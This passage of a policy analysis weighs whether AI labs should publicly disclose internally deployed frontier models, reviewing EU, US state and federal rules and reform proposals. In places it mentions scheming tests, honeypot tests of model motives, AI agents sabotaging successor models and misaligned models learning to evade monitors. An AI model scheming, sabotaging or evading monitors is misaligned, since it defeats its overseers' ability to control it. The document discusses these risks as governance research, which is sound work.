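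Another passage in Recital 97 exempts models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most powerful ones, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Most frontier models would be in that group, so the passage as a whole favours Kwon and Casper's reading. However, recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create duties by themselves. A model used only by staff in San Francisco would also need some connection to the EU for the Act to apply. Andrš concludes, more cautiously than Kwon and Casper, that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act because it is only used in-house. That seems about right until a regulator or court decides a case.

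If the Act does apply, it has the earliest trigger of any of these laws. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the European threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the duty can arise before training has finished and before any employee has used the model. The notification is not public.

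The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Unlike the EU's separate database of high-risk AI systems, this list would cover frontier models themselves, so listing an unreleased model would publicly disclose that it exists. But the Act sets no deadline for the first version, and the Commission must protect trade secrets and confidential business information when it publishes. A developer would surely argue that the existence of an unannounced model is confidential. The Commission would then have to decide, with little guidance from the Act, whether a model's name alone reveals enough to justify leaving it off the list.

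The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, covers internal use in more detail than the Act does. Its glossary defines "use" to include use by the company itself, as Maheshwari and colleagues note. Measure 7.1 requires a description of how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including its use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. That description is close to what an outsider would want to know about Model 2.

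But Measure 7.1 is part of the rules for Model Reports, which are due when a company places a model on the market, as Kwon and Casper point out. The European AI Office therefore learns about a model's internal history when the model is released. If the model stays inside the company, the office may receive only the company's general safety framework, unless the argument from Recital 97 succeeds and the model counts as placed on the market anyway. Signatories must, however, report serious incidents at any point in a model's life. The reports go to the AI Office, and the Code asks companies to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

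### The federal government

Congress has not enacted a law on frontier models. According to CSIS, the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate them, though recent advances in the models' capabilities have renewed attention to the risks. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to disclose an internal model to anyone.

Kwon and Casper analyse the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 and that went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. This is far more than any state can demand. A company that trained a large model only for its own research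 would arguably have to take part, since the bill covers systems developed for use in interstate commerce.

The bill would be hard to enforce against internal models. It would prohibit a developer that had not complied from deploying a system, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition would not affect a company that released nothing. The department would also need to know that a model existed before it could request the weights. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of the bill, and that the government would find out only from a whistleblower or an eventual release.

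Securities law may have led labs to disclose more about internal use than any federal AI policy has. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose material risks, and Anthropic acknowledged in the filing for its share offering that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatically faster research. Anyone can read such a filing. But the duty covers risks that matter to investors, does not require a list of models, and applies less fully to companies that stay private.

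### Kwon and Casper's gaps, checked against the texts

Kwon and Casper trace the weaknesses in these laws to product regulation, where the rules start to apply when a company sells what it has developed. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins. In AI law, they identify problems of scope, change over time and information. Their account mostly matches the statutes, but some details differ in ways that matter for anyone drafting a better rule.

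They criticise California and New York for not defining "extensive" internal use, which they treat as the threshold for regulation. The omission matters less than they suggest, because the word appears only in the list of topics that a framework must cover, where companies have to explain how they review risks before using a model extensively. The duty to send summaries applies to any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, extensive or not.

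The revenue test leaves a larger gap. In both states, the duties on internal use apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates. A well-funded laboratory that trained a frontier model, used it only for its own research and sold nothing could fall below that threshold. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to provide a framework or summaries, or register in New York.

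Disclosure rules can miss gradual changes to a system. Kwon and Casper give the hypothetical example of a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day through February. By March it may be much more capable, but if the company treats each change as minor, none of them triggers a disclosure. The statutes allow this because a developer's own framework determines when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The EU's Code is somewhat better because it ties updates to changes in capability, such as access to new tools, but the company still judges whether a change is material.

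They also describe the American summaries as quarterly, but that is only the default schedule. Even a strict quarterly schedule could easily miss the period before a model is announced. California could have heard about Mythos Preview a week before the announcement if Anthropic's summaries were due at the end of each calendar quarter, but more than five weeks after it if they were due in mid-February and mid-May.

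The information problem is that regulators cannot ask about models they do not know exist. California's clause on forwarding reports to other agencies mentions only incident reports and employee reports, not the internal-use summaries, so another agency may never see what the Office of Emergency Services learns from those summaries. Kwon and Casper overstate California's clause when they write that both states may forward reports to other agencies.

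They suggest that whether rules apply could depend on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work, or on something measurable, such as how much computing power staff have used to run it. The measurable trigger would be harder to evade, but it might catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Either trigger would replace the sale of a system as the point at which rules start to apply. None of the American laws has made that change for public disclosure.

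| Law or measure | Does internal use trigger a duty? | Who receives the information, and when? | Does it make an internal model's existence public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, for large developers | Department of Financial Services, every three months by default | No; the public list names companies only, though the office might be able to require more |
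| Illinois SB 315 | Probably, as in California | State officials, and independent auditors from 2028 | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Disputed; notification depends on training compute | European Commission, within two weeks of passing the threshold | Possibly, if the Commission's list includes unreleased models |
| EU Code of Practice | Partly, for signatories | European AI Office, mainly when a model reaches the market | Not normally |
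| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Arguably, but without effective enforcement | Department of Energy, on request | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No legal duty, because it is voluntary | Nobody is legally entitled to it | No |

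## What have reformers proposed that labs disclose?

Most reformers want labs to disclose how they use and control their internal models. Few have asked labs to state publicly only that a model exists. Several proposals would give the details mainly to officials, and a few would also give the public a summary. The most demanding would stop a lab from using a model to build its successor until the public can use that model too.

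### Reports for selected recipients

Stix and colleagues made the mildest proposal, in April 2025. They wanted companies to share information about an internal system's capabilities, evaluations and safety measures with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. Each company would put this information in a system card, completed before anyone at the company started using the system. They also recommended that companies restrict who can use their most advanced systems, set up a board to oversee internal deployment, and test for "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

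The recommendations are voluntary. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer companies access to energy or better security, for example, in return for transparency. A company that agreed would tell a few officials, but not the public, about a model before its staff started using it, which is earlier than any American law requires.

### A standard risk report

California and New York do not list what companies must include in their summaries of the risks from internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide published in April 2026 by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, suggests what to include. A company that followed it could use one report for both states and the EU's Code of Practice. The guide is mainly for companies' own evaluation and safety teams, and in several places it recommends more than the law requires.

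A company would first ask whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released. The system might be more capable, have fewer safeguards (as a helpful-only version does), or have been trained in a new way that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out, for example to reason in strings of numbers that people cannot read. If the system is riskier, the company would check whether it undermines the existing safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that using a model is acceptably safe. If it does, the company should give the regulator an updated safety case within 14 days. If nothing important has changed, the company would still report every three months, but could largely repeat its last report. Adding one tool or rewriting a model's standing instructions would not trigger an early report, but the quarterly reports should cover small changes that add up.

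For Mythos Preview, the full report would have been due by about 10 March, two weeks after wide staff use began and four weeks before the announcement.

The report covers the means, motive and opportunity for two dangers, a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses one. Evidence about a model's means includes the share of software tasks in the company's own code that it can complete. Evidence about its motives could come from "honeypot" tests, which offer the model a chance to act against its developer when nobody seems to be watching. Its opportunity depends on its permissions and on how closely the company monitors it. For employees, the company would report how much more help with dangerous tasks the internal model can give than public models can, how it vets staff, and how many people have each level of access.

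Delaney and colleagues propose that companies send the part on employees only to regulators, in a separate confidential annex. The part on AI misbehaviour could also appear in a public summary, from which a company could redact anything that would endanger its intellectual property or public safety. The company would also have to give the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusions and explain why it left out any of the recommended kinds of evidence.

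A company with several similar models in use could report on the riskiest one and explain why the same argument covers the others. The regulator would then learn that the riskiest model exists, but might not get a full list.

### Disclosure to the public

In October 2024, shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Foundation for American Innovation published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, which included an early proposal to tell the public about models still in development. A policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who disagreed about the bill wrote it together. They proposed telling the public when a lab first observes that it has reached a major new capability, as defined in the lab's own safety plan. The lab would not have to explain how it had done so. It could disclose the capability through the federal AI Safety Institute (now the Center for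 AI Standards and Innovation), which could keep the lab's name secret.

Disclosing major new capabilities is similar to disclosing that a model exists, but not the same. The public might learn that some lab had a model capable of serious cyberattacks, but not which lab or which model. A lab would not have to announce a model without a major new capability, even if every employee used it. The duty to disclose could also start before internal deployment, since a lab may observe a capability in testing.

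FAI also asked that labs publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, and safety cases for their internal models. Labs could redact the safety cases if necessary, and no regulator would have to approve them. FAI wanted employees who report extreme risks or violations of the law to have protections like those in the final version of SB 1047.

Legislators have adopted only parts of these proposals. The state laws require safety frameworks but not safety cases for particular models, and California protects some whistleblowers. No state requires labs to announce new capabilities. The closest thing to such an announcement so far is probably Anthropic's warning to investors that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatically faster research.

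The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, which makes 23 recommendations on AI research automation, repeats some of these requests. It asks companies and industry bodies to publish information about trends and risks in this area. It also asks Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks, and to legislate on incident reporting, whistleblowers and documents that describe how models should behave.

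Charnock and colleagues made a much more detailed proposal for public reporting in 2026. They list example questions in four categories and discuss which answers a company could safely publish.

| Category | Examples of what a company would disclose | What the public could see | What only regulators and trusted evaluators would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill; how internal models differ from public ones; how much of the company's internal AI use runs on them | Scores and broad comparisons; a model's relation to public models, after a short delay | Detailed figures on computing power |
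| Usage | Types of task; how long models work without human steering; how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews | General types of task, such as coding or generating data | The exact workflows and how much autonomy models have in them |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems; attempts to fool them; results of misalignment tests | How the company trains models to behave well; an outline of the safeguards | Details of particular monitors and filters |
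| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how the company reviews its rules | An outline of the policies | Which employees have access; details of audits |

For now, they would let labs decide what to publish and what to report confidentially. They also pick out four questions that they think would bring large benefits at little cost to companies:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and how would it respond?
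- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safety measures are in place?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

None of their questions asks for a model's name or the date staff started using it. The list is written for readers who already know that internal models exist and need to learn more about them. Still, an honest public answer to the question about capabilities would often reveal that a stronger model exists. Anthropic gave this kind of answer when it disclosed that Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

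Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to an extra section in system cards. System cards appear only when a company releases a model, and they may leave out internal work unrelated to that model. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Charnock and colleagues suggest counting a change as significant if the old safety case no longer holds, which is the test Delaney and colleagues use. But they would also have companies report any new use of a model for privileged tasks, even if the old safety case covers it. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to compile an inventory of its internal models. Each company would then have a private list of the kind a public registry would need.

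### A federal reporting duty

Labs could adopt all of these proposals voluntarily. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, calls for a binding federal law. It would cover developers that have trained or started to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training models in the past year. Because the second test is based on spending rather than revenue, the law would cover a well-funded lab that sells nothing, which the state laws on internal use might not cover. The blueprint also counts internal use as deployment.

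ARI proposed that each company send the government a confidential quarterly report on how far it has automated its AI research. The company would also file a report within four business days of discovering a material change in that automation. ARI modeled this on the reports that listed companies file with the US securities regulator.

The reports would rely mainly on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each category of research, or the share of AI outputs that a human examines. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI had done, but only as a supplement. They would also have to show that human oversight was meaningful, for example that people can and do intervene before the AI's work feeds into further research, and that they have time to check it properly.

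Companies would publish summaries for only one of the four categories of information, the one covering safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would publish an annual report with combined figures. The blueprint also calls for regular public risk reports, but it ties the publication of a model's test results to the model's release. It does not require companies to tell the public the name of an unreleased model, or even that the model exists.

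Officials would know far more, because they would test models and inspect each company's safety practices from the outset. In an emergency, they could order a company to stop using a model internally. The order would expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described an ARI framework that would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. Here too, the government would be the main recipient of the information. Earlier that month, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), an expert brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, called for safeguards on risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as on public releases. If the state laws followed that principle, a company's duties would depend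 less on whether it had given outsiders access.

### Evaluators inside the company, and a waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that AI companies permanently host outside "embedded evaluators" with access similar to an employee's. This was the first step of a plan he set out in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he reports that the company has begun working with them.

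The second essay also outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader measures to pace the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. A state could then presumably require labs to disclose that internal models exist.

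An evaluator with an employee's access would probably know about all the models in wide use at the company, and might be able to use them. That would be more access than METR's team had for its November assessment, when it could not directly use Anthropic's unreleased models. But whether the public also learned about a model would depend on what the evaluators could publish.

The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). In the meantime, the company could continue with the best model it was already using.

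Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*.

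The 14-day commitment restricts only work that uses a new model to improve later models. Staff could still use the model from the first day for other work, such as customer support. It is also unclear how the commitment applies to models still in training. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that staff widely used Mythos Preview "during the later stages of its development". Taken literally, a commitment about the first 14 days after training would not cover that use, though Anthropic may intend it to.

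A waiting period does not by itself require a company to announce anything, but to enforce one, officials would need at least a confidential record of which models exist and when each finished training.

### Release before research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would go further and require that the public have access to the model during a waiting period. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes an industry-wide rule that would bar labs from using a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use the model for at least 90 days.

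Labs would not have to release every model, or release any model immediately after training it. They could take time to add safeguards, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research. Releasing a safeguarded version would apparently count as releasing the less restricted one, since in Patel's example Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable was also publicly available.

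The rule would have changed Anthropic's plans considerably. Mythos Preview never went on general release, so Anthropic would have had to release some version of it before using it to develop later models. The same would have applied to Model 2.

The public would automatically learn about any model at least 90 days before a lab began using it to build the next one. But a company could still keep a model secret if it used the model only for something else, such as the analysis of users' behaviour that worries Kwon and Casper.

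Eight days earlier, on 24 November, Brinton had similarly proposed that labs should do their research only with models they have already released.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Recipient | Trigger | Timing | Content | Would the public learn that a model exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Cleared staff and government agencies | Planned internal use | Before that use starts | Capabilities, evaluations and safety measures | No |
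| Delaney and colleagues | Regulators; redacted summaries for the public | A riskier internal system that undermines the safety case | Within 14 days, and every three months | Means, motive and opportunity, for models and for staff | Probably, from the summary, unless the company redacts it |
| FAI, first measure | The public, possibly through a federal institute | A major new capability | When the lab first observes it | The fact that a lab has reached the capability | Partly; the lab could stay anonymous |
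| Charnock and colleagues | The public, with details for regulators and evaluators | A significant change in internal use | At the time of the change, or every 90 days | Capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance | Often, by implication |
| ARI | The federal government; limited summaries for the public | A calendar quarter, or a material change in research automation | Quarterly, or within four business days | Measures of automation and human oversight | Not necessarily |
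| Amodei, embedded evaluators | Evaluators inside the company | None; access is continuous | Throughout | Whatever employee-like access reveals | Only if the evaluators can publish it |
| Amodei, waiting period | Nobody, though officials would need records to enforce it | The end of a model's training | 60 to 90 days before use in AI research; 14 in Anthropic's voluntary version | None | No |
| Patel | The public | Planned use of a model to build its successor | At least 90 days before that use | Access to the model, with safeguards | Yes |
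| Brinton | The public | Planned use of a model in the lab's research | Before that use | Access to the model | Yes |

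## What are the arguments for and against telling the public?

Most objections to telling the public about internal models are objections to publishing details about them. Disclosing only that a model exists and that staff use it reveals little sensitive information. It also teaches the public little, so the case for it depends on what people could do once they knew.

### Asking about a model by name

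In 2024 FAI noted that every frontier company claims to want democratic decisions about AI, but argued that such decisions are impossible while the public, and even many experts, have no idea what the companies are building. An uninformed public might support a clumsy law, or no law when one is needed. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar problem for auditors. A major unannounced internal deployment could account for a disproportionate share of a company's risk, and an auditor who looks only at announced models may miss it.

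One argument against a public list is that people can know labs have stronger private models without one, and a senator can ask a company what it has. But a company can answer such a broad question in general terms, which is harder to do when the question is about a specific model. After Anthropic mentioned Model 2, for example, Axios was able to ask about it and got an explanation.

The argument for disclosure is strongest for a company that may release nothing for years. Stix and colleagues point to Safe Superintelligence, a startup whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence. They think the company will very likely keep everything it builds before that product internal. A law that requires a public report only on release would not require the company to tell the public about those earlier systems.

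### Warning of how fast AI is advancing

Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that society must have a say in how people use it. Outsiders will tend to notice such a change late, as the forum post *speculating on secret intelligence explosions* explains. Staff see each improvement as it happens, so progress looks smooth to them, while the public sees only the releases. If progress speeds up and releases keep coming at the same intervals, each release is a bigger jump than the last. A sceptic in the same discussion doubts that progress will jump at all, but the case for disclosure holds even if progress is smooth inside the company, as long as the public finds out about it late.

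Disclosing only that a model exists would do little to show the public how fast AI is progressing. The entry for a new model could describe a small improvement or an enormous one, and METR needed test scores to show that progress had sped up. Dated entries would show how often a company moves its staff to a new model, but that is a crude sign of pace because some companies may switch often for small gains.

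Disclosing a system's name without details also encourages guesswork. After Mythos Preview leaked, a host of the Bankless podcast episode *Claude Mythos* speculated that it might be 100 times better than Opus 4.6, and called that conservative. Anthropic's own index showed roughly six months of progress at the old rate, far less than a hundredfold improvement. One podcast is weak evidence of how the public would react to a list of internal systems, but it suggests that disclosing only that a system exists can alarm people without informing them.

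### Will companies keep more of their models to themselves?

Patel makes the fullest case that secrecy will grow if nobody intervenes. He first argues that releasing a model slows down work on the next one. The company has to build filters and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for things customers want, such as making slides, that don't help with AI research.

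Patel expects releases to become unpopular too. He thinks AI is only a year or two from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish. After that, each release could threaten another group of workers and provoke the government, while using the same model privately would provoke nobody. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first would also gain less by releasing, because it would earn far more from superintelligence than from a little extra use of its current models. A company that follows these incentives will release less, and later. Stix and colleagues made part of this argument in 2025, and added that keeping a model private stops competitors from using it.

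Some figures in a leaked letter from Situational Awareness, an investment fund, support Patel, who cites the letter in a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026). The fund estimates that Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. It also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. The second figure doesn't show that customers matter less, because it includes training the models that Anthropic sells. The rise in the first figure is stronger evidence, if the estimates are right.

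The record on release delays is mixed. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* notes that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before release and kept o1, an early reasoning model, secret for ten months. It adds that companies had since begun to release models fairly soon after testing them, largely because of competition. A forum comment, *if the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues*, also saw no trend towards longer delays, but suggested that the gap in capability could still grow a lot. The events of 2026 fit Patel's view better, since Mythos Preview never went on general release and Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2.

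Government action, as well as company incentives, can widen the gap between internal and public models. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists two cases in which the US government held a model back, by placing export controls on Claude Fable and by restricting GPT-5.6. Its author worries that such well-meant delays do harm by widening the gap, and tentatively advises against them unless AI development slows down as well.

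Patel's argument also faces a commercial objection. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares, boasted of a $30 trillion market for its products. A company that has raised money on that promise can't easily stop serving customers. But Mills reports that some people think companies could keep their best models internal and sell products for business, science and mathematics, so that outsiders benefit without getting the model itself. If that works, a company could keep its secrets without losing its revenue.

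Even if Patel is only partly right, the public will learn less each year from rules that apply only when a model is released, which strengthens the case for a separate duty to disclose that internal models exist. This duty would also weaken one of the incentives he describes, because a company could no longer avoid public reaction by keeping a model internal.

Patel wants public release to be compulsory because he thinks a model too dangerous for the public is certainly too dangerous to build its own successor. If a company's monitors can't catch a user who is making a bioweapon, he argues, they can't be trusted to catch AI agents that are sabotaging the next model. AdamYedidia found this persuasive, but doubted that a trouble-free period of public use would be good evidence that a model was safe for AI research, because public users would mostly give it different work and different access.

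### Power in a few hands

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, AI Futures Project argues that secretly training AGI, meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, would raise the risk of losing control of the system and concentrate power in the hands of the few people who had it. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. Charnock and colleagues cite them on the danger that insiders misuse a powerful internal model with nobody outside to check them. FAI thought it conceivable that only AI companies and perhaps a few top American officials would know about such systems, and called this incompatible with a republican form of government. Stix and colleagues quote a comparison with wartime codebreakers, whose work was so valuable because so few people knew about it.

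Disclosing that a model exists, however, would leave the same people in control of it. The forum post *model access for third parties* argues that outside safety researchers need to use the best models, and it expects public models to lag three to six months behind. Its author thinks that if AI speeds up research ever more quickly, the advantage insiders get from that lag could grow from 2 times to 60 times. The higher figure depends on a forecast of steep acceleration, but disclosure alone would not reduce even the lower one. It could still give legislators, courts and the company's own employees a chance to object.

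A disclosure duty would work least well in the most dangerous case, a conspiracy by a few people with access to a model. A model that only five people can use is much better suited to a conspiracy than one that thousands of employees use, and those five would be the least likely to disclose it.

### Something for staff and auditors to check

If a company published a list of its internally deployed systems, its employees could notice omissions. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosure creates a record that others can use to check a company's later claims and conduct, and they cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. They also concede that outsiders can hardly verify a report on internal models without access to the models, so a company could understate its risks.

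A model's existence is easier to check than almost anything else a company might disclose about it. An engineer who works with a model every day can tell, without special expertise, whether the company's public list includes it. If disclosure were required, leaving the model out would be a violation the engineer could report, which it isn't now. An auditor could also compare the list with the company's own inventory of models.

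A company could still get around the check by describing a new model as a version of an old one. Charnock and colleagues, drawing on METR, also warn that companies may investigate their own safety practices less if they have to publish what they learn. Existence disclosure avoids this problem because a company will know that its staff use a model whether or not it investigates.

### Thieves and hostile states

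An announcement might tell a foreign intelligence service which company to steal from and when. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the head of the Alignment Research Center argues that labs should pause work on their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and model weights. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence during a period of very fast progress, and the labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Charnock and colleagues add that an unreleased model is especially hard to assess, so outsiders cannot judge how much damage a thief could do with it.

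Christiano's remedy is better security, though, and it's hard to see how keeping a model's existence secret could replace that. A state capable of stealing the weights can presumably also learn about the model by recruiting an employee or from news outlets such as Axios. The leaders of the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from most of Congress, while Soviet agents inside the project passed details of it to Moscow. Secrecy may protect better against criminals with fewer resources, who would not know there was a new model to steal unless its existence was disclosed.

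Some details about a system may need to stay private even if its existence is disclosed. Charnock and colleagues would publish only an outline of safeguards such as monitors and filters, because an attacker or a misaligned model could learn from a fuller description how to evade them. They see less risk in describing the methods a company uses to train good behaviour into its models, since this generally reveals no specific weakness.

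### Would rivals speed up?

News of a much stronger model shows every competitor that such a model is possible, and may lead some of them to cut their testing short. Charnock and colleagues worry mainly about a narrower case, in which a company reports that it has moved a lot of computing power to internal use and its competitors feel they have to do the same. They consider the overall risk of racing minimal because transparency would improve outside oversight. Better oversight is a benefit to weigh against racing, but it doesn't show that competitors wouldn't race.

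Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might "cool" the race by sharing less, yet they also expect those companies to put all their effort into improving their models in private. Competitors would then react less to each other's news but might not slow down at all.

Nobody appears to have measured whether one lab's disclosure changed another lab's spending or schedule, and the few relevant episodes are hard to interpret. Stix and colleagues mention an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic kept its model private, but other companies still rushed into chatbots, so one company's silence was not enough to prevent the rush. However, a popular product set it off, and a model's entry in a public list might have had a much smaller effect.

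Events in autumn 2026 are weak evidence in the other direction. Karpf notes that after Anthropic had disclosed Model 2 and much about the pace of its research, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal for a slowdown. Mills reports that Altman also praised his own chief scientist's plan for industry-wide limits. But public support for a slowdown is easy to express, and both men's companies may have been speeding up at the time.

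How much an announcement matters also depends on what rivals already know. They have seen the mathematical results from unreleased models and read the same leaks as everyone else. The Situational Awareness letter indicates that a well-connected investor can even estimate how much a lab uses its own models. But labs can sometimes keep a model secret for a while, as happened with o1, and the Redwood Research piece was written by someone who follows the labs closely yet usually gets no private information about what new models can do. Rivals probably know that stronger models exist but not how strong they are. It is harder to judge what foreign governments know. Disclosing that a model exists would therefore be most informative to people with no contacts in the industry, who are also the least able to race.

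### Trade secrets and schedules

The clearest drawback of disclosing that a system exists is that it gives away timing. To address this, Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay.

Pretraining is over by the time most staff are using a model, so the announcement reveals a past success rather than a plan. Companies also publish plans when it suits them. Anthropic announced the delay to its next pretraining run, so at least one leading company evidently thinks it can tolerate competitors knowing its rough schedule. But years of dated entries would reveal more than a single announcement, such as how long the company takes to develop each new generation.

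Whether a disclosure is risky depends heavily on which fact the company discloses:

| Fact disclosed | Use to thieves | Spur to rivals | Trade secret revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use an unreleased model | Small, if they already suspect it | Small, unless it is a surprise | A training run has succeeded |
| The date that use began | Very small | Small | The company's schedule, over several entries |
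| How the model compares with public ones | Shows how valuable it is | Probably large, if the lead is large | Little about methods |
| The share of computing power for internal use | Small | Large, if it rises sharply | Research strategy |
| How particular monitors and filters work | Large | Small | Some security methods |

Only the first two rows concern a system's existence, and neither contains a large risk. The information in the third row would be the most useful as a public warning, but the worry about racing also becomes serious there. Charnock and colleagues still list it among their four priorities.

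### Advertising

One objection to disclosure is that "We have built something too powerful to release" is a good advertisement. Karpf comes closest to making this objection. Writing about Amodei's first essay on slowing down, he points out that Amodei is asking for restraint while running the company that is winning the race, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the second essay. But that was only one morning, and the news was about a waiting period and a delayed model, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to an entry in a list.

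Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype, and he is open about the commercial advantages of looking responsible. In his second essay he writes that many recruits joined because of some good practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, some of what looks like marketing also pressures competitors to behave better, though he is a chief executive describing his own strategy.

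A legal duty would probably make disclosure less useful as advertising. Companies can now choose to reveal a model when it has produced a famous proof. A fixed form and deadline would require every company to make the same dull statement, even about disappointing models.

### False reassurance

The strongest remaining objection is that a list of names might satisfy people who ought to demand more. A legislator could consider the problem solved after voting for it, and a company could boast of full compliance while the public knew nothing about what its models did. Charnock and colleagues admit that developers could treat any proposed standard as a ceiling. They also fear that publishing information about governance would let a company cite a competitor's weaker rules as an excuse for not improving its own.

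This objection applies more to disclosing that a system exists than to disclosing details about it, because an entry that records only the system's existence contains so little. The reply is that the entry is meant to help people see which questions to ask, not to reassure them. Its value depends on whether someone asks those questions and whether the company has to answer. This same problem has come up in privacy law for decades.

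### Telling only the government

Confidential reporting avoids many of these difficulties, and most reformers favour some form of it. An early proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (July 2023) would have developers confidentially register their large models and describe their size, training and known capabilities, with substantial penalties for deceptive entries. This would give officials some basis for judging whether a model is dangerous, which a public list of names cannot provide.

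The case for keeping the content of disclosures confidential is strong, because rivals would not see it and companies might be franker. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers are less averse to scrutiny when they are promised confidentiality, because a bad finding then does less damage to their reputation. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees.

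But officials may not have the staff to use what they receive. METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks on one subject at one company and still disagreed about the answer. An office that received summaries from several companies every quarter would need many such evaluators, or it would have to accept the summaries without checking them. It would also need strong security. The Carnegie proposal warned that hackers would target the registry, and a database describing every lab's best models would be far more valuable to them than a public list of names.

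Officials may also want the models for themselves. A government can regulate a lab while also buying its models for intelligence and military use. In 2026 the US government was already deciding who could use Fable and GPT-5.6. Those may have been sensible safety decisions, but if only officials knew about a model, nobody else could question their motives. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments offer companies energy and security in exchange for transparency, which would give officials a further stake in a company's success. FAI presents secret control by officials as a possibility but gives no example of it, so this concern rests on officials' incentives.

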